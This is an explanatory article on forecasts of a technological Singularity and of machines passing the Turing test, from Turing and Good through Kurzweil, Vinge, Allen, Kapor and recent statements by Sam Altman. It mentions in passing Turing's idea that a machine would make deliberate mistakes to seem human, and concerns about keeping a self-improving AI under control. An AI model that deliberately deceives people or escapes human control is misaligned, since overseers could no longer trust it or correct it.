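# Forecasts of a Technological Singularity and of Software That Converses Like a Human

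## What is being forecast: a Singularity and a machine that can converse

Since 1950, mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have tried to predict when two events will happen. One is a technological Singularity, a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. The other is the arrival of software that converses as well as a person, so that someone typing questions cannot tell whether a human is typing the answers.

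The British mathematician Alan Turing made separate forecasts for machines that converse like people and machines that outthink them, though a date for one is often treated as a date for the other. In his May 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, first printed in 1999, he said it was probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. He also discussed the danger of machines that think more intelligently than we do, and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

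### Three senses of "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, which does not make clear which of the two men chose the word and does not mention thinking machines.

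The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how quickly, since it doesn't specify how long each generation takes or how much better it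 is than the one before.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the term "Singularity" and its capital letter. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, adopted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and emphasized what people can know about it. Vinge compared the change to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this early because their most careful extrapolations kept reaching a point beyond which they could not see. Vinge also distinguished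 his meaning from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He extrapolated from these long-run trends to forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

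By then the word had at least three meanings, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into schools. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, pairs each school with its best-known author:

- **Intelligence explosion (Good).** Machines that are better than people at designing machines design their own successors. This is a claim about a cause.
- **Event horizon (Vinge).** Once minds greater than ours are at work, people can no longer predict what happens. This is a claim about the limits of knowledge.
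- **Accelerating change (Kurzweil).** Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong version, as Yudkowsky states it, the change follows smooth and typically exponential curves, which makes prediction possible.

The strong version of accelerating change conflicts with the event horizon, because a forecaster cannot extend a curve to 2045 and beyond while holding that prediction fails once superhuman minds arrive. An exponential curve also has no special point, since it doubles at the same interval throughout, so anyone who reads a date for the Singularity off one must first choose a threshold. An intelligence explosion, however, is compatible with an event horizon. In the same paper, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

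Whether the Singularity has already happened depends on what the word means. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. He may well be right if the word means accelerating change. Vinge's sense would require minds greater than ours, and Good's would require machines that design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

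### The Turing test

The conversing machine is more sharply defined than the Singularity. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking whether machines can think, but dropped the question because settling it by the common use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This gives the form now usual, in which a judge questions one machine and one person, knowing that there is one of each, and picks the human.

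In the two-party form, the judge talks to one witness at a time, who may be a human or a machine. Turing noted in 1950 that examiners already use this version with students, in the viva voce, to test whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it parrot-fashion. He described it more fully in a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). In that version, a jury questions a series of hidden witnesses, some of them human. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. It may use tricks to seem human, such as pausing before an answer or making spelling mistakes.

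Scores from the two forms of the test have to be read differently. In the three-party form, a judge compares a machine and a person side by side and would be right half the time by tossing a coin. A perfect imitation therefore holds judges to 50%, and anything above that measures how far the machine falls short. The two-party form, with one witness at a time, has no such floor. A suspicious judge can call every witness a machine, and will then identify every machine correctly and every human wrongly. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's broadcasts, found signs of this bias. At a January 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in the two-party form, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In ten interviews with Parry, an early program that simulated a paranoid patient, judges made five mistakes, and in four of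 them they took a human for the computer. The numbers are small, but both sets of errors show the same bias, and Copeland concludes that the three-party form is the better test. A score from the two-party form means little without a second figure for how often the same judges recognised real people as people.

Turing based his test on typed conversation, rather than chess or a school examination, partly because text separates the intellect from the body. He did not want to penalise a machine "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions". More importantly, questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour. His specimen interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then a sum, then a chess move. The witness takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Whether or not Turing meant the slip, he remarks later in the paper that a machine playing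 well would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. An interrogator can also ask the witness to explain an answer, which is hard for a machine that only plays back stored material. In another specimen, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with "a summer's day" and is asked why "a spring day" would not do. The witness replies that it would not scan, and the interrogator then asks about winter.

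Turing conceded that the game is weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing thought this objection was strong, but that it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. On this reasoning, a pass is much stronger evidence about whether a machine can think than a failure is.

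### Turing's two forecasts

The October 1950 forecast that made the test famous was that in "about fifty years' time", or about the year 2000, programmed computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. The computers would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, some six thousand times as much as the Manchester machine of the day had.

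This is a modest target, since judges would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if they could not tell the machine from a person at all. Copeland notes that several commentators have reversed the figures and credited Turing with predicting that machines would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have shifted so far that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

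Turing gave a very different number in the BBC discussion of January 1952. Newman suggested that a match between man and machine was surely a long time off if the machine was to stand any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." Counted from the broadcast, that is 2052 at the earliest.

The wording appears accurate. The script that Copeland printed carries a note that the BBC's Talks Department had not checked it against the broadcast, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who has worked on Turing's radio scripts, gives the same "at least 100 years" in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Proudfoot also explains that the four men were reading out prepared remarks and that Turing had revised his the most, so the phrase was not a slip of the tongue.

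In 1950 Turing's date was 2000, and fifteen months later it was 2052 or beyond. Copeland's explanation is that the 1952 answer concerns a more substantial kind of success, in which jurors who may ask anything would have to misjudge the machine as often as they misjudge a man imitating a woman. That seems a better reading than the alternative, that Turing may have grown more cautious. A BBC producer who met him suspected that a bad reception for the 1950 paper had made him so, but the producer wrote this before the radio talk of May 1951, in which Turing cheerfully repeated the end-of-century date. Copeland's explanation does not fit perfectly, because the 1950 game did not restrict the questions either, and in the 1951 talk Turing promised a machine that would be extremely hard to detect without saying how long the questioning would last. The questioners clearly changed, however, from an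 average interrogator with five minutes in 1950 to a jury in 1952 with no time limit and with Max Newman, one of the ablest mathematicians in Britain, helping to set the questions.

The two ends of this range are a short test, which lasts minutes and uses ordinary judges, as in the forecast of 1950, and a long test, which lasts hours and uses informed judges who try hard to expose the machine. Turing's two dates suggest that moving from the short test towards the long one can add half a century or more to a forecast, even if the forecaster expects computers to improve at the same rate.

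### From a human-level machine to a changed world

Most forecasts of a Singularity share a chain of three steps, which the physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, sets out with letters:

- **A.** People build computers of at least human intelligence.
- **B.** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed ours.
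- **C.** The world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable. This is the Singularity.

In Nielsen's version, C can happen only through B, and B only through A, so a Singularity cannot be more probable than human-level machines. He credits this chain to Vinge, but Vinge listed other routes besides intelligent computers: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Someone who expects one of these could believe that C will happen without A.

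Good's argument also begins beyond A, with a machine that outdoes the cleverest human being at everything. A machine that only equals a typical person could not design its successor, since a typical person could not design it either. Vinge had little doubt that more intelligent beings would follow soon after human equivalents, but that is an additional premise, which someone who accepts A can reject.

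Conversation tests only part of A, human-level AI, which means a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do. A long conversation with no questions barred would sample a good deal of that work, as Turing intended. Five minutes of small talk samples very little, and no typed exchange of ordinary length shows whether a machine can carry a research project through several months of dead ends. B requires skill at designing better machines. A program could have that skill and still fail the Turing test because it answers too fast and knows too much, or it could converse well without having the skill. Passing the test is therefore some evidence for A, and is relevant to B and C only to the extent that they depend on A.

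Forecasts of all these events tend to give a number of years from now, so the starting year matters.

| Made in | By | Event | Wording | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Average judge right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About fifty years | About 2000 |
| 1951 | Turing | Machines more intelligent than people | Within the next millennium, if at all | By about 2950 |
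| 1952 | Turing | Machine stands a chance with no questions barred | At least 100 years | 2052 or later |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century, more probable than not | By 2000 |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | A surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005 to 2030 |
| 2011 | Nielsen | Human-level computers (A), and the Singularity (C) | Within 100 years | By 2111 |

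Two of these statements mention a hundred years. Turing gave it as a minimum for a demanding conversation, while Nielsen set it as a maximum, counted from January 2011. Nielsen stipulated the limit to make his question definite and did not predict that anything would happen by then. Repeating "within a century" in 2026 without the starting year extends his limit by fifteen years. Vinge avoided this problem by adding the actual dates after he wrote "during the next thirty years", because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years.

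## The case that the Singularity is near

Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge both started from the falling price of computation and predicted a Singularity in the first half of this century. Kurzweil calculated particular years from a general law about technology and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge gave a range of dates, and later put more weight on how many different projects might lead to it. Neither thought faster chips would be enough, and much of the argument since then has been about where the software would come from.

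### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both speed up because each stage yields better methods for making the next. For example, engineers use this year's computers to design next year's. Spending creates a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the rate of growth also increases.

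Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the computing speed that $1,000, in constant dollars, would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The plot uses a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the speed by the same factor. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on this scale, but Kurzweil's line bends upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

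*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into a small model. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, the solution becomes a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. That would explain the bend in the plot. Kurzweil considers the model conservative, because real innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But the model has no term for problems getting harder once researchers have solved the easy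 ones, and his critics think that term matters most.

Kurzweil blames most bad forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that change will continue at the pace people are used to. He estimates that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the pace it ends with gives that figure. Compounding continuously gives about 15,000 years, too small a difference to affect his argument. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure a "year of progress" the way one can measure calculations per second, which is the kind of measurement he bases his dates on.

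Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, doesn't claim to know which company or chip design will win. He compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole very reliably. The comparison suits the price of computing, which many competing firms push down at once, much better than it suits a single scientific breakthrough.

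### From the price of a brain to 2029

Kurzweil's 2005 book estimates how much computing a brain does by scaling up the computation engineers needed to imitate parts of the nervous system. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the image-processing layer of the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. He judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ a second in all. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so it would need roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Scaling up from a model of how people locate sounds also gives about 10¹⁴, and scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹, but thought that only someone copying a particular person's mind might need that much.

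These estimates agree well, but they all assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation, per gram or per neuron, as the sensory and motor parts that engineers understood first. Kurzweil answers that an error here would hardly matter, because by his reckoning being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the Singularity by about eight years.

The extrapolation starts from 2005, when a personal computer costing about $1,000 did roughly 10⁹ calculations per second. Matching the brain takes 10¹⁶, which is ten million times as many, or a little over 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, a $1,000 computer matches the brain in 2028.

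Kurzweil's own dates are earlier because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, the curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 2023, the formula gives 6 × 3.40^1.23 − 11, or about 16, so the curve reaches one brain for $1,000 that year. The book's main text takes 2025 from a chart, then moves the date up to about 2020 by counting on special-purpose chips and the idle time of computers connected to the Internet. All these dates fall within eight years of each other, a narrow spread for a ten-million-fold gap, which explains why Kurzweil regarded the hardware question as nearly closed.

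Progress in software is harder to chart. Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to develop the software by reverse-engineering the brain. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's reasoning. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and researchers were turning new data into working models soon after getting it. By 2005 they had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect models of every region by the mid-2020s, after which engineers could use the brain's methods in their own designs. He expected the combination of hardware and software to let computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

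AI Impacts points out that this shows software improving fast in some sense, but never compares its progress with that of hardware or measures it in years. That is a serious gap. Doubling the resolution of a scan does not imply that the people looking at it understand twice as much.

Kurzweil expected machines that reached the human level to pass it at once, mainly because machines can copy what they learn. His company spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, correcting its errors over thousands of hours of recordings. Any other computer could then load the result in seconds, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy that knowledge into someone else's brain. He also expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, the feedback that Good had described.

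### Why Kurzweil expected to win his bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a long test by 2029. His essay on the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win*, relies on the same trends in hardware and brain scanning. The essay adds that people can put into writing whatever they know and much of what they feel, so a judge at a keyboard can move in a few sentences from a childhood memory to a joke to a news item, and can touch on any part of human thought. On this view, a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to satisfy a competent judge, and its lack of a face or voice would take nothing important away from the test.

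The claim makes the test hard, but it also suggests how a machine might prepare for it. If writing can carry the whole of human thought, then a machine that learns to read could learn most of what it needs from books. Kurzweil had described this in his 2001 essay, where he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century and then to read all of the world's literature. The only thing a machine couldn't look up would be a human past of its own, which it would have to invent.

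People may be able to express any thought in words to a reader who has lived a human life, but it doesn't follow that a reader who hasn't could recover those thoughts from the words.

### A billion times all human brains: 2045

Kurzweil dated the Singularity by comparing the computing capacity the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains. He put the brains' combined capacity at 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. He did not think a $1,000 computer equal to one brain would amount to a Singularity.

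Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Since a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living people. He thought this would still not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would come to 10³⁵, a billion times all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

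One can test how firm these years are by comparing them with a doubling every year from 10⁹ in 2005 and with the curve that Kurzweil fitted.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling every year from 2005 | Kurzweil's fitted curve | Date in the book's main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 2028 | 2023 | 2025, or about 2020 with special chips and idle computers |
| 10¹⁷ | 2032 | 2026 | Early 2030s |
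| 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 2061 | 2049 | Mid-2040s |

The choice of method barely changes the date for one brain, but it does change the date for the Singularity. Going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or about one every six months. If the doubling time had stayed at a year, computing would reach Kurzweil's own threshold around 2061, and even his fitted curve doesn't reach it until 2049. The 2045 date therefore requires growth in computing to keep accelerating, which the hardware half of the 2029 date does not.

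The threshold for the Singularity, machines a billion times as powerful as humanity, is also a choice. AI Impacts asks why such machines would transform the world when machines equal to humanity, in the early 2030s, would not. The book contains no calculation that answers this. Kurzweil assumes that a thousandfold increase takes about eight years, so a threshold of one million would have put the Singularity in the late 2030s. AI Impacts suggests reading a billion as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, and that reading makes more sense.

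### Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030

Vinge used much less arithmetic. He wrote in 1993 that he based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside that period, but he does not say that he derived it from Moravec's estimate.

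A minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could mean the machines were ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

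He did not think anyone could stop it. Every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful but would never "wake up". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule, and he kept his original dates. He now called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. This claim is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it sets aside the chance of a catastrophe that would stop progress.

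By 2010, Vinge counted the number of possible routes to the Singularity among the strongest arguments for it. His list included "Digital Gaia", a world with sensors and processors embedded in everything, alongside AI and most of the other routes he had named in 1993. If one route fails, another may succeed. The argument would be stronger if the routes were independent, but Vinge himself had noted in 1993 that three of his four routes depended largely on better hardware. A stall in hardware would therefore have hurt all three.

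Counting several routes also makes it harder to say when the event has happened. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Most people wouldn't call that pair a superhuman being, but he didn't say how capable a pair would have to be to count as one.

### Infinity and the S-curve

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, notes that a mathematical function with a singularity usually goes to infinity there. But exponential and double exponential functions have finite values at every date.

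The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in an essay called *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere along the curve, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer has great difficulty seeing in. He gives the Internet as an example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth along the same curve took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed ordinary life.

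Some growth equations do reach infinity at a definite date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes one, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Kurzweil rejected it as a model of the real world because matter and energy appear to be finite and because a double exponential fits the data. His reasoning is sound, but it means the 2045 date depends on the threshold he chose.

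The second objection is that exponential growth in nature tends to stop. Rabbits released in Australia multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space, and a graph of such growth is S-shaped. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. In his view, a new technology then takes over and starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves together produce continuing exponential growth. Computing had already gone through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

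The physical limits on computation are far above what Kurzweil's forecast requires. In the 2005 book he cites a calculation by the MIT professor Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even the 10⁴² that Kurzweil allows for a machine that stays cool is far more than the 10²⁶ his date requires. But these limits don't guarantee that engineers will have the next technology ready when the current one stops improving. The historical record includes only four such transitions, a small sample. Kurzweil told Kelly that nobody may extend an exponential trend without checking that new methods are available to sustain it, and for that reason he spent much of the book on candidates. The forecast therefore depends on engineering judgments about particular technologies as well as on the trend.

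### Allen's complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves focused mostly on software rather than hardware. They argued that Kurzweil's dates would require a massive acceleration in the science of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument. Human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves expected none of these to produce it by 2045.

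They doubted the first route because of what they called the complexity brake. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes them as writing that evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find, so understanding gets harder as it advances. If that is right, doubling a scanner's resolution may reveal new problems as fast as it solves old ones.

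The neuroscientist Christof Koch calculated how long it would take to work out the interactions among 2 million components, roughly the number of neurons he counted in the visual cortex. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports his answer as on the order of ten million years, even with computers improving at the pace of Moore's law. Koch did not conclude that the task is hopeless. Engineers group the parts of a circuit into modules, and if the brain has modules too, researchers can study each one without tracing every possible interaction.

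Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book, which Kurzweil had written to answer exactly such criticisms. His main answer to the brake was a point he had also made to Kelly in 2006. The genome contains the brain's design, but without its repetitions it holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so much of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times. In the cerebellum, for example, the genome describes the basic wiring once and growth repeats it billions of times.

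This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own design, but a weaker one to the brake itself, because we can't judge from a recipe's length how long it will take to decipher. Kurzweil also acknowledged that a brain becomes about a billion times more complex than its genome as it interacts with the world, and an adult's abilities depend on that added complexity too.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can simulate a system they do not understand if they can scan it well enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves's counterargument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also needs to know how the parts work together. They allowed one exception, for the rare and unexpected insights that change the course of a science.

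### Software that learned from text

The programs that now hold conversations are large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. Their developers did not need brain scans or a model of the auditory cortex or the cerebellum to build them. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion but weakens his argument for it, which relied on brain scans.

The success of training on text helps the case because it removes much of the force of the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves may have been right about how slowly neuroscience would advance, but developers could build software that converses without waiting for it. Training on text could reasonably count as the kind of unexpected insight they allowed for. Cannon's point that engineers need not understand the mind to build one has held up better than his method of scanning. Kurzweil had described the route that worked, though he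 found the one through the brain more compelling. He wrote in 2001 about neural networks that would read the world's literature, and he told Kelly in 2006 that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms and until recently had not been a major one.

Kurzweil's reasons for his dates have been weakened. He based his date for software on trends in brain scanning, which turned out to have little to do with it. His figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is an estimate of what a simulated brain would need, not of how much text or computing a language model needs in training. The price of $1,000 no longer matters either, because developers train these models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. If a machine passes a long test by 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year partly for the wrong reasons, and his success would then be weaker evidence for 2045 than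 it might seem. His more general argument survives, because cheaper computing does keep making new methods practical, including some that nobody planned for.

Training on text also changes the order in which abilities arrive. A working model of the whole brain should produce all human abilities at roughly the same time, so good conversation would be a fair sign of the rest. A program trained on text may converse well long before it can do other things that people do. Kurzweil claimed in 2002 that written language carries the whole of human thought. If it does, the same training should also produce the other abilities, but otherwise conversation will be an unreliable guide to them.

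### The case since 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), Kurzweil keeps both of his dates, expecting AI to reach the human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045. A Cato Institute review describes the book as an argument that events are proving its 2005 predecessor right. The review also describes people augmenting themselves with computing power millions of times beyond their biology, whereas the 2005 book predicted machines a billion times as powerful as all of humanity. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first measures one person's gain and the second a whole civilisation's, but they do show that the description of the event has changed more than its date.

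Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has also become more ambitious. In 2005, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then, which he took as a sign of human-level intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a stronger version that he has often repeated since, in which AI matches people at everything "any human being can do" by the same year. Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor even if the machine fell well short of this stronger prediction.

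Sam Altman of OpenAI now expects the Singularity sooner than Kurzweil does, but gives no year. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December 2026. In July he had said that we were already in it. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless he meant accelerating change in July and machines much smarter than people in December. The rest of the interview supports that reading. Altman said that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to have an intuition about what they can do or how quickly, which is close to Vinge's idea of an event horizon. He would not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

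His evidence was mostly about what AI systems and their users can already do. He gave the example of companies with two or three founders and large numbers of AI agents, which he said were not possible on that scale a year earlier. This is evidence of fast progress, though it comes from someone whose company sells the product, and it does not show how far away the threshold is.

Altman also said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if people started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. He wants governments to limit how far models may surpass people, at least until people become smarter themselves. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any such limit. If Altman is right that a limit is possible, the date of the Singularity depends partly on what governments decide, and neither Kurzweil's curves nor Vinge's range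 allows for that.

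## The case that conversing machines are decades or centuries away

Like Allen and Greaves, most people who expected conversing machines much later than Kurzweil did had doubts about the software, not the hardware. Some argued about conversation specifically, saying that a machine has no human life to talk about, that nobody can write common sense down as rules, or that no mathematical model fits a dialogue. Others argued that human-level AI as a whole was far off, citing unanswered scientific questions or the slow progress researchers saw in their own fields. The success of large language models contradicts at least one premise of each argument, but seldom all its premises.

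### Bodies, feelings and unwritten knowledge

Mitch Kapor defended his side of the 2002 bet in an essay with the same title as Kurzweil's, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). To pass the Turing test, he wrote, a computer must communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He argued that people have bodies and senses, that their feelings shape what they can think, and that they talk to each other about all of this. A clever judge trying to expose a machine will therefore ask about such things, and a computer that has never been cold or embarrassed will have no experience of its own to draw on.

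Kapor also disputed the suggestion that a machine could learn about human life by reading. People learn mainly from experience, he argued, and book learning only adds to it. Most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they can use it but have never put it into words. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and the judge would notice the gaps.

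Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called Kapor's essay a thorough statement of "the classic arguments" against such machines arriving within several decades. He agreed that emotion is central to intelligence, but he thought that engineers who modelled the brain would also model its emotional abilities, and that a machine could have a virtual body. Kapor had compared him favourably with future machines, but Kurzweil replied that he only had to think of all the books he would like to read to realise how limited his own capacity was.

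That last remark has mattered more than the virtual body. Language models have never had a childhood or a toothache, but they have been trained on far more descriptions of both than any person could read. Kapor's premise that books leave out what a judge would ask about now looks wrong for most questions. People may never state their tacit knowledge as explicit rules, but they reveal much of it in novels, complaints and advice to strangers, and a program that learns to continue such texts picks up much of it. In short tests, judges have since mistaken language models for people.

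Kapor's other main premise, that the machine has had no human experiences, still stands, but it matters less than he thought because the judge sees only the text. A judge could still identify the machine by asking about something that people know from physical experience and have never written about. Such questions are hard to think of, since nobody has written them down either, and developers now train models on pictures, sound and video as well as text. But a long test gives an informed judge hours to look for them.

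The bet remains open until the end of 2029. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a machine will pass the test on the bet's terms. The combined forecast of 525 people is an 85% chance that one will.

### Common sense as a set of rules

The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible, and his best-known evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen." In a story about a child who has been looking for his toy box, any reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. To choose the right meaning, a translator needs to know how big these things usually are, as well as having grammar and a dictionary.

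Bar-Hillel dismissed as fantasy the obvious remedy, which was to give the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. People can work out new facts whenever they need them, so the number they know is unlimited and nobody could list them all in advance. The same difficulty affects a program that converses, since ordinary talk is full of sentences like the one about the pen.

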